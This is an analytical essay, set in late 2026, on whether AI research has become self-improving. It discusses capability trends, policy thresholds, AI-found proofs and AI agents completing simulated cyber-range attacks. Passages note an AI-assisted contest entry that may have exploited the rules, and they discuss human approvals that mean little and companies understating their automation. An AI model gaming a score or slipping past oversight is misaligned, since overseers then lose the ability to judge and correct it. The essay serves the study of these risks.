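AI progress has sped up once before, when AI itself can have contributed little. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Measured uplift from AI was still not clearly above zero in early 2025.

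Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the shape of this speed-up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as software quality does in the growth equation when r is above 1.

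A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit alone means little. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only and compared its predictions with the results of the following six months. It repeated the test, adding one observation to the early data each time, until the data ran out. It also checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve performed best. Its conclusions held when it counted only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

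Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best predicted progress on those three. Reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, the WeirdML index, had not accelerated. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted tasks, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

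A self-improving loop should produce a curve that keeps bending upward, rather than one that bends once where the new method comes in, as a pair of straight lines does. The result is only moderate evidence against a loop as the cause of the 2024 speed-up, because several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The study also dates from April 2026, halfway through the year in which METR found Anthropic's pace doubling.

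A one-time change of method can look like a self-improving loop for years, because a company spends little on a new method at first and can increase that spending very quickly. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total training compute grows fourfold. After about two and a half years, it would use all the training compute and could then grow only as fast as the total. Until then, models would improve unusually fast even if AI contributed nothing to the research. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If growth doesn't slow, and no other new method explains why, a loop becomes more likely.

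Buying more chips for experiments can also make ordinary progress look like a self-improving loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. But companies also use chips for experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more experiment compute for them. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by four and the company quadruples experiment compute to match, software progresses four times as fast, compared with 2.1 times as fast without the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Even if AI was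 the reason for buying the chips, an acceleration that depends on buying them faster is not a self-sustaining loop in the sense used here.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved closer to tenfold. A chart of the best AI models can likewise show acceleration when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

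### Taking the AI away

If AI is causing the acceleration, removing it should slow research down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines how to measure this effect. AI gives a company an uplift of four if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

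No company could run that experiment, but METR has run a smaller one, in which software developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without. It has become harder to run as the tools have improved. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so it probably underestimates how much AI helps. METR also thinks the trial missed the developers who use AI most, who would be the most informative about AI companies.

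Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. Anthropic used a staff survey to support its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the answers provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up.

Even a perfect experiment would show only that researchers depend on AI. AI research would also slow down if engineers lost their compilers (the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions), but that wouldn't be evidence of a self-improving loop. A short withdrawal could also exaggerate the effect, because people who have delegated their coding for a year may at first be slower than they were before they had AI. The uplift would point to a loop only if it were large enough to account for the acceleration. On Cotra's figures, doubling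 overall progress would take roughly a tenfold uplift.

### Whether the speed-ups grow

This sign comes closest to the definition of a loop, but it takes the longest to see. Suppose the latest doubling of software quality took 91 days. The next doubling takes 85 days in the earlier example with r at 1.2, and 105 days in the version where a fixed stock of chips makes the loop fade. Companies can easily move a release by more than that 20-day difference, so one generation of models isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Five doublings later, a doubling takes 64 days if the loop continues and 182 if it fades.

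A rising uplift is not enough, since by Cotra's reasoning even a steady faster pace requires one. The pace itself has to keep rising.

Single jumps are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend in 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines why. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If size explains the jump, progress may slow again in later models, though perhaps not to its earlier pace. The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the date chosen as the start of the new trend. One date gives 1.86 times the old pace, and another gives 4.28 times.

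In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that this reading no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the chart. Ruling out a single jump removes one pattern that could be mistaken for a self-improving loop, but a faster trend over a year is still consistent with a loop that will fade.

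### Gains that survive at full scale

AI agents can run thousands of small experiments, but a company trains only a few models at the largest size. A self-improving loop works only if what agents learn from small models improves the large ones. Progress could still be ordinary if agents are very good at tuning small models but rarely find anything that matters in a large training run.

Small experiments can make an idea look worse or better than it would at larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient when it used 30 times as many. Both amounts are tiny by current standards. An agent that judged ideas by the smallest experiments would have greatly underrated the transformer,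 and it would also keep some ideas whose benefits fade as models grow.

A company can test for this by training models of several sizes with and without a change that an agent has proposed. If the change helps the biggest models at least as much as the smallest, the benefit will probably carry over to the next training run. One useful measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

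These curves are valuable because companies rarely share such data, but they don't show how much of the fall in loss comes from bigger training runs and how much from better algorithms and data, or whether people or agents found the improvements. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training. If AI mostly speeds up work on reinforcement learning, where a computer can score many of the results, a company could have the beginnings of a self-improving loop and still have an ordinary loss curve.

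### Who chooses and who judges

For a loop to run without extra staff, AI has to take over more of the research judgement. Otherwise, the people who supply that judgement become the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues propose several ways to track this. Whenever a company makes a major decision, such as launching a large training run or dividing compute between teams, it could record whether AI supplied the options, the analysis, or a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Software could log how researchers spend their time. A shift from designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their results would be strong evidence of automation. A company could also list the actions its agents may take without approval.

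Each record can mislead. To protect their reputations, staff may play down AI's part in a decision. Time spent reviewing may rise because the company changed its priorities, and a rule requiring human approval means little if people approve everything. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing people, AI, and teams of both on the same research tasks. If the teams did no better than AI alone, people would be adding nothing to the quality of that work.

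Headcount is a particularly poor guide to whether AI research has become self-improving. As long as some essential work still needs people, AI can make each of them more valuable, so a company may hire more researchers even as it automates research.

Acceleration can also be far out of proportion to automation. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except the choice of research direction. Its records would show extensive automation, but its progress might not accelerate, because everything would wait for a few people to decide. If AI then learned to make those decisions, progress could speed up dramatically while the records barely changed. Progress can also accelerate well before full automation, and METR criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking this possibility. The continued presence of human decision-makers is therefore only weak evidence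 against a loop, though it is stronger evidence if their decisions are visibly delaying the work.

### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two alternative conditions, and either is enough. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

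- AI progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
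- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that rate would make it grow 81-fold in a year.

The choice of baseline matters because reasoning models sped up progress in 2024. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier wording of the policy, which used progress between 2018 and 2024 as the baseline. By that measure, the speed-up would have been much of the way to a doubling. The current wording includes the speed-up in the baseline, as long as AI contributed little to causing it.

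The condition about the cause is looser, since it requires only that AI's role be plausible. That suits a safety rule, which should take effect before the proof is complete, but it also means a company can cross the threshold without strong evidence of a loop. Cotra believes Anthropic has already done so.

"High" is one of two levels for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it by helping as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the models it released that July had reached this level. High requires a modest uplift, since on Davidson and Houlden's parameters even doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by only about a quarter.

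"Critical", the highest level in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is close to the narrow sense of recursive self-improvement. A model reaches it by fully automating AI research. The evidence can be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company could therefore meet Anthropic's condition and still be far below Critical.

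### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can follow benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and now two companies' loss curves. They can also roughly estimate a company's compute from its spending, and its hiring from sites such as LinkedIn. This is enough to tell whether released models are improving faster, and to make a fair guess at whether spending explains it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the measurement of ability is becoming less certain.

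The cause is much harder to see from outside. Only a company knows how much its researchers rely on AI, which discoveries came from agents, whether those discoveries worked in its largest training runs, and who made the decisions. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which would use records that companies already keep.

One sign is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute spending to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86% without any new automation. The company would also need to report how it divides its compute. It would be better evidence if a growing share of that compute went to agents working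 inside the company, especially compared with the share that serves customers.

Companies may be reluctant to publish such figures, and those that fear regulation have a reason to understate how much they have automated. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals, with independent groups checking the companies' numbers. They also warn that many of the measures lag behind events, which may leave little time to respond once the figures look worrying.

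Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Secrecy still limits what others can check. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since an AI discovery that made the largest training runs cheaper would be excellent evidence of a loop, and competitors would want to copy it. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organizations in its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

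## Mathematical proofs as evidence

Outsiders have to trust much of what AI companies report about their own research, but anyone with a large enough computer can check a formal proof. The mathematical results of late 2026 are therefore among the best-established facts about what AI can do. What they imply about AI research is much less clear and depends partly on how people and machines divided the work.

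### Who did what

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about a function whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis for a family of similar functions.

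Alpöge chose the problem, and he had been preparing for it since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the search to where something similar might work. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In one of his examples, an older proof of a related theorem relies on a function having the same zero several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated the effect by chaining together many copies of a known operation, and Claude suggested how long the chain had to be. His timeline covers six weeks and starts from a result that OpenAI had announced.

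The November proof is easy to confuse with an earlier result. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August, quotes a prompt in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis that time, so the November proof did not come from this layman's request. Anthropic reported that Claude did make progress on the related question of how large a share of the zeros must lie on the line. Mathematicians had pushed that share up to 41.6% over several decades, and Claude raised it to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

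The August result is less famous, but it is better evidence of what a model can do without expert direction. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Claude then went through 54 papers to make sure nobody had found the result before, and recommended that a number theorist check it. Claude showed some research judgement in recognizing that a by-product of a failed attempt was worth having, but it was Sumner who decided to continue after the first 650 ideas failed.

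In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of a conjecture about class groups. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this rule fails, and a system's class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. For the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, they predicted that the part of the group associated with any odd prime has an average size of 2. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971, but for 5 they had not been able to show even that the average is finite.

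DeepMind's Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, proved that the average for 5 is indeed 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work. He was the only human collaborator, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), and Cogentic itself wrote the computer-checked version of the proof. 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026) reports that a week earlier, Google had posted six other papers that Cogentic produced from only a statement of each problem, with no mathematician involved.

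Two of the autumn's results are about algorithms. The first concerns two problems that computer scientists had used for decades to judge how hard other problems are. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard assumption was that no method could do much better than n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, where n is the number of items. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists understood it and checked it as they simplified and strengthened it.

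The second is about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual fast method takes about n log n operations for n data points. On October 6, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer. On November 24 the company proved that, in the standard model of such computations, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) notes that this result has a machine-checked proof.

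People had singled out nearly all these questions long before AI answered them, so the AI systems rarely had to work out what was worth proving. Expert guidance ranged from a great deal, in Alpöge's case, to none.

### What a proof checker does

Most of the results were checked with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can test every step. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written kernel checked all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in under 28 minutes.

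A kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but the proof might still be of the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore sets four conditions. The statement of the hypothesis must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the kernel must accept the proof. For the third condition, volunteers used two tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

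None of this requires anyone to understand the argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reports that all his checks passed, including those of a 76,000-line version that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted five days after the original. But his guide for human readers, 265 pages long by November 22, relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove.

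Checking each step also lets an unreliable author write a very long proof. The five main theorems in Alpöge's proof depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and lemmas. If an author got each one right 99.999% of the time, the chance of getting them all right without a checker would be about one in three million. A checker identifies the pieces that fail, so the author can redo them.

The result of the kernel's check can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The main obstacle used to be the labour of translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, which AI has largely removed. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which Anthropic says would otherwise have taken years.

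A formal checker doesn't explain all of the progress in mathematics, however. In Sumner's August experiment, Claude searched using numerical tests and had its subagents review each other's work, and the Lean version came only at the end. Even so, a numerical test against known zeros is quick and takes little compute.

A proof assistant's kernel gives the same result every time it checks a given proof, but experiments on training methods are noisy and can take a lot of computing to settle. As an illustration, suppose an idea would lower a small model's loss by 0.1%, while random differences between runs, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, typically shift the loss by 0.3%. To distinguish the improvement from luck by the usual statistical standard, a researcher needs about 72 runs with the change and 72 without it. If each run takes a day on eight chips, the comparison takes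 1,152 chip-days, and the result still applies only to small models.

### From proofs to self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the proofs are a warning because the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same production line might soon reach it.

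Several facts support him. The systems were general-purpose rather than built to prove theorems. Sumner ran his August experiment in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and Claude models also write most of the company's code. The work also seems to have needed new ideas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Some of the autumn's other results are algorithms, and much of AI research is a search for better algorithms. Finally, a model that does well in one subject usually does well in others.

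Yudkowsky also responds to the suspicion that AI companies choose whichever famous problems suit their models. He notes that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking among theorems, but the people who named it were choosing within mathematics, where a computer can check success. Nobody had agreed on an equally famous test of research judgement.

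The proof also came as a surprise. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus still put it at 2035 just before the announcement. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes, before the end of 2026. This surprise is a good reason to be less confident in any forecast that AI will be unable to do something, including AI research, for another decade, but it isn't by itself a sign of a self-improving loop.

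### General models and new ideas

General-purpose models did this work, so they can't be dismissed as the equivalent of chess computers, which could only play chess. But this doesn't show how far their ability extends. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis carries over to little beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

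AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding, so a model could speed it up even if it were very bad at unrelated tasks, such as planning a wedding. Failure at such tasks is therefore weaker evidence against near-term self-improvement than it seems. It matters more whether mathematical ability extends to the parts of AI research least like mathematics, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run and deciding whether to believe a noisy result.

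The evidence that Claude had new ideas deserves some weight. Alpöge is well placed to judge what surprised him, and he reports being surprised tens of times. In August, Claude had built mostly on existing papers, which it connected in a way their authors had not. Much good human research works the same way, though a sceptic might call it recombination, and Tao had counted a new connection as one of the two things a proof would need. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the November proof without Alpöge, because no one has tried it with a non-mathematician in his place.

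A better objection is that testing an idea can take far more computing in AI research than in mathematics. Claude could fail 650 times in August because each failure took relatively little computing time. If each had needed the 1,152 chip-days of the training example above, the failures alone would have occupied 10,000 chips for about 75 days. A competent AI researcher would discard most of the ideas before testing them, relying on a sense of what tends to work in large models. The mathematical results are weak evidence of whether AI has that sense, since a system can succeed without it when tests take little computing.

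This objection gets weaker as models improve. A model that needs fewer attempts per proof may well have learned to recognize bad ideas early, and that skill might transfer to AI research. To test this, companies could publish how many attempts each theorem took and how that number has changed between models. A decline would be better evidence about AI research than a proof of another famous theorem.

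### Do the new algorithms speed anything up?

Most of the algorithmic results save very little, though they seem to be the most direct link between mathematics and self-improvement, which requires AI to find better algorithms.

For 3SUM, the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, so the old number of steps divided by the new one is n^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers that is about 1.017, so the new method saves 1.6% of the steps. It would halve the steps only if the list had about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

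| Problem | Steps before | Steps now | Input | Steps saved, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1 billion numbers | 1.6% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 1 million points | 0.7% |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n√(log n) | 1 billion data points | 82% |

Ignoring constants matters here because the formulas describe only how the work grows with n, not the fixed factor that multiplies it. If each step of the new 3SUM method took 2% longer than a step of the old one, the new method would be slower at a billion numbers. The Fourier result has a much larger margin, but its advantage would also disappear if its fixed factor were more than about 5.5 times that of the old method.

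In an extreme case, one of Google's November papers gives a method for factoring large numbers with a provable running time, whereas the proof for the method used in practice is incomplete. According to 杨, the new formula contains a constant of 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical method. In the usual formula for such methods, this constant is in the exponent. With the constant there, the proven upper limit on the running time for the 2,048-bit numbers common in cryptography is far longer than the time needed to try every possible divisor.

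Small first improvements to an algorithm sometimes lead to large ones. *How much has discovery accelerated?* recounts that the best known exponent for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 by 1990. The 3SUM exponent may fall in the same way now that one method has got below 2. But neither 3SUM nor shortest paths accounts for much of the computing in AI development. A transformer spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and when METR looked in August, the exponent for that had not improved since 2024.

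The arithmetic therefore shows that these algorithms will not make AI training noticeably cheaper. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same models could find algorithms that would. The goal for 3SUM was to refute a theoretical assumption, which an improvement of any size would do. A model trying to speed up a training run would look for an improvement large enough to matter in practice.

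### Abilities that rise together

Even if the theorems are useless to AI developers, they could still be a symptom of a general improvement that also covers AI research. The evidence for this is that benchmark scores in different subjects rise together. Researchers who combine benchmarks into one index rely on this pattern. Epoch AI, for example, built its mathematics index from a formula in which the chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

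σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is model i's ability, expressed as a single number, b_j is how hard question j is, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If θ_i predicts a model's results on many kinds of question, that may suggest, but does not prove, that the model has one underlying ability that both proofs and AI research draw on.

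The conclusion doesn't follow from rising scores alone. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but making a child taller would not teach it any words. Newer models likewise have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, which would raise all their scores even if the abilities were unrelated. A more informative test is whether other abilities also improve faster when something speeds up progress in one.

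The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was roughly that kind of push, because their developers trained them heavily on checkable tasks. Progress sped up afterwards on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study, but not on the WeirdML index. That index arguably most resembles small-scale AI research, because a model has to write code that trains a small machine-learning system on unusual data.

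WeirdML also has automatic scoring, so a checkable result was evidently not enough to produce the speed-up. The limit of five attempts may explain the difference, if the large gains depend on making many attempts. One benchmark with a short history is weak evidence that AI research will lag, but it is a reason not to assume that every ability improves at the same speed.

FrontierMath, the main benchmark for advanced mathematics and one of the inputs to Epoch AI's index, can do little to settle the matter because the questions in its four tiers have answers that their authors already know. A model could therefore get full marks without discovering anything. Now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century and a half, open problems are a better guide to the limits of its mathematical ability than FrontierMath scores.

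### AI research has numbers to optimize too

A good deal of AI research is not hard to check, which weakens the argument that mathematics is a special case because its results are easier to check. Engineers can measure how fast a piece of code runs, how well a model predicts text, or how many words a chip produces per second. An AI system could try to improve those numbers much as it searches for proofs.

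AI companies already use AI to reduce the cost of building and running AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%. (A kernel here is a small piece of code that runs directly on the chips, unrelated to Lean's kernel.) OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

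They also had limits. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of the kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. To keep reducing training time, a system would have to keep finding other components to speed up.

The compute needed per test also rises rapidly as the tests get closer to what matters. The next table shows how many tests of each kind could be run with 1,000 chip-days, using round numbers for illustration.

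| What the test measures | Cost of one test | Tests for 1,000 chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small piece of code | 10 seconds on 1 chip | 8.6 million |
| Loss of a small model | 1 day on 8 chips | 125 |
| Loss of a very large model | 30 days on 10,000 chips | 0.003 |

Making code faster closely resembles searching for proofs, and AI should do very well at it. With small models, 125 runs would be too few to answer even the one question in the earlier example, which needed 144. Searching by trial and error is impossible at the largest scale, so a person or an AI has to predict the result from smaller experiments.

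A score can also be a poor measure of the real goal. In a public contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, one AI-assisted entry reached a record time, but the organizers have not acknowledged it, and it may have exploited the wording of the rules. Lean's users guard against a similar problem by comparing the proved statement with one that experts wrote separately. AI developers have no such reference for "a more capable model", and a method that improves the score may leave the model no better at anything else.

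Optimization problems have numerical scores, but by August 2026 METR had found no clear sign that public progress on them had sped up as it had in mathematics, though companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves. The difference suggests that the resources a test requires and how well it matches the goal matter more than whether a score exists.

AI companies could narrow the gap without waiting for cheaper experiments. Each has an archive of past training runs, including failures, and could hide the results and ask a model to predict which of two changes worked better. A computer could grade each prediction in a fraction of a second, so a model could train on this part of research judgement in much the same way as on proofs. The archive would contain only ideas that someone had thought worth trying, at scales the company had already reached, so the model would still have to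 apply what it learned to larger systems and more unusual ideas.

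## Hacking ability as evidence

Hacking is closer than theorem-proving to the daily work of an AI engineer. An attacker reads unfamiliar code, works out how a large system behaves, and spends hours writing and debugging small programs. If either skill is good evidence of ability at AI research, hacking should be the better evidence. But a computer can check a break-in as easily as a proof, which may explain much of the recent progress.

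### What the tests measure

An attacker usually has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the software or its setup) and then develop an exploit (a working method of using that flaw to do something the owner did not allow). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating these as one skill, because a model can improve a lot at one and little at the other.

Exploit tests measure the second skill. In CyberGym, a model reads a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and must write input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if a repaired version of the program does not crash on the same input. ExploitBench is more demanding and covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores models on a ladder of 16 capabilities, and a model gets full marks for making the engine run any code the model chooses.

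A cyber range tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds ranges that simulate company networks. The agent starts with basic access to the network and a goal, and it has to find and carry out every step in between. The Decoder, an AI news site, points out that a model could fail a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep to a plan for long enough. A complete success is easier to interpret because it requires both abilities.

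### From a weak network to a hardened one

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled that success rate and had also solved Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

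| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
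| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody deliberately left a way into Zero Energy, the range in the last three rows. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, which follows many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to gain control of the research department's Windows machines.

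GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Luck is not a plausible explanation for 12 successes in 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of that result. At 30%, Mythos Preview's success rate on the easier range in April, the chance would be about one in two million.

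However, the test conditions helped the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the results don't show that they could have completed that first stage. The mistake can't fully explain their success in the later stages, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

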